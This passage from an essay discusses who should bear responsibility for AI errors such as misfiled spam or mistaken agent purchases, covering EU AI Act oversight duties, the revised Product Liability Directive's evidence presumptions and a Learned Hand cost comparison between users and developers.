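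*Notices to affected users* are necessary because fixing the software doesn't recover what people have already lost. In the earlier example of a spam folder that deletes messages after 30 days, 71% of misfiled messages would still be unseen on day 10, and a notice sent then could let users recover them. After day 30, it could only inform them of the loss. A useful notice would list the affected messages and the deadline for recovering them, rather than just state that "We have fixed an issue with spam filtering."

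### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article explicitly requires that these people have enough time.

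Htin argues that laws on human oversight require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can do the task. This seems a little unfair to Article 14, which largely covers what overseers must be able to do. But a legal duty to keep people aware of automation bias doesn't remove the bias, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention still applies to people overseeing compliant systems.

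The article doesn't apply to most everyday products because they aren't high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Autocorrect, spam filters and shopping agents don't normally qualify. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI also don't apply to people using it for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody has to train consumers or give them the authority to intervene.

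The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### When a consumer can't prove a hidden defect

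The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could help consumers sooner. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect is difficult when the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

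- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.
- The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

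Htin's summary of the directive leaves out the requirement to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Without that requirement, a claimant could win just because a product was complicated.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Someone whose agent permanently deletes the family photographs might have a claim, though compensation for the photographs' sentimental value would depend on national law. A business that loses its customer database wouldn't have a claim under the directive. An applicant who missed a job offer because of a spam filter wouldn't have one either, because lost income alone doesn't count as damage. The presumptions also can't help people who never discover that an error harmed them.

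### Should users or developers carry the duty?

The best argument for user oversight is that only the user knows what the output is for, a point Glassman and colleagues make about writing. A developer can't decide whether a sentence sounds right in a letter to an old friend. The user is also often the only person present when an agent is about to spend money.

The case for moving the duty to developers is that users often can't do what oversight requires. Passi and Singh borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. Htin gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin sees her distraction as a predictable result of passive monitoring. That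 is a reason for a company not to rely on such a driver, but it doesn't fully excuse her for watching television in a moving test car.

Htin also relies on the *Learned Hand formula*, which US courts use to judge negligence. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution although

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a spam filter with 2 million users causes one in 10,000 of them to lose €2,000 each year. The expected loss is €400,000 in total, or €0.20 per user. If monitoring that costs €200,000 would prevent this loss, then under the formula the developer should pay for it. If every user instead spent an hour a year checking the spam folder, and an hour is worth €10, the total cost would be €20 million. A user who doesn't check is behaving reasonably, because checking would cost €10 to avoid an expected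 loss of €0.20.

The result would be different for an agent that asks whether to spend €900 on a flight. The user can read the dates in a few seconds, and the developer can't know which weekend the user meant. It seems sensible to hold users responsible for errors they can easily see and judge, and developers responsible for errors users can't observe and for making the prompt readable.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to share the duty with the organisations that deploy them. Those organisations can provide training, set rules and decide who may halt an agent. A consumer at home has no such organisation, so either the developer does its share of the work or nobody does.

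Htin proposes that the law presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Companies would then know in advance what the law requires. But unless the standard required disclosure, a company could document every step and still never tell a user that it had lost their mail.
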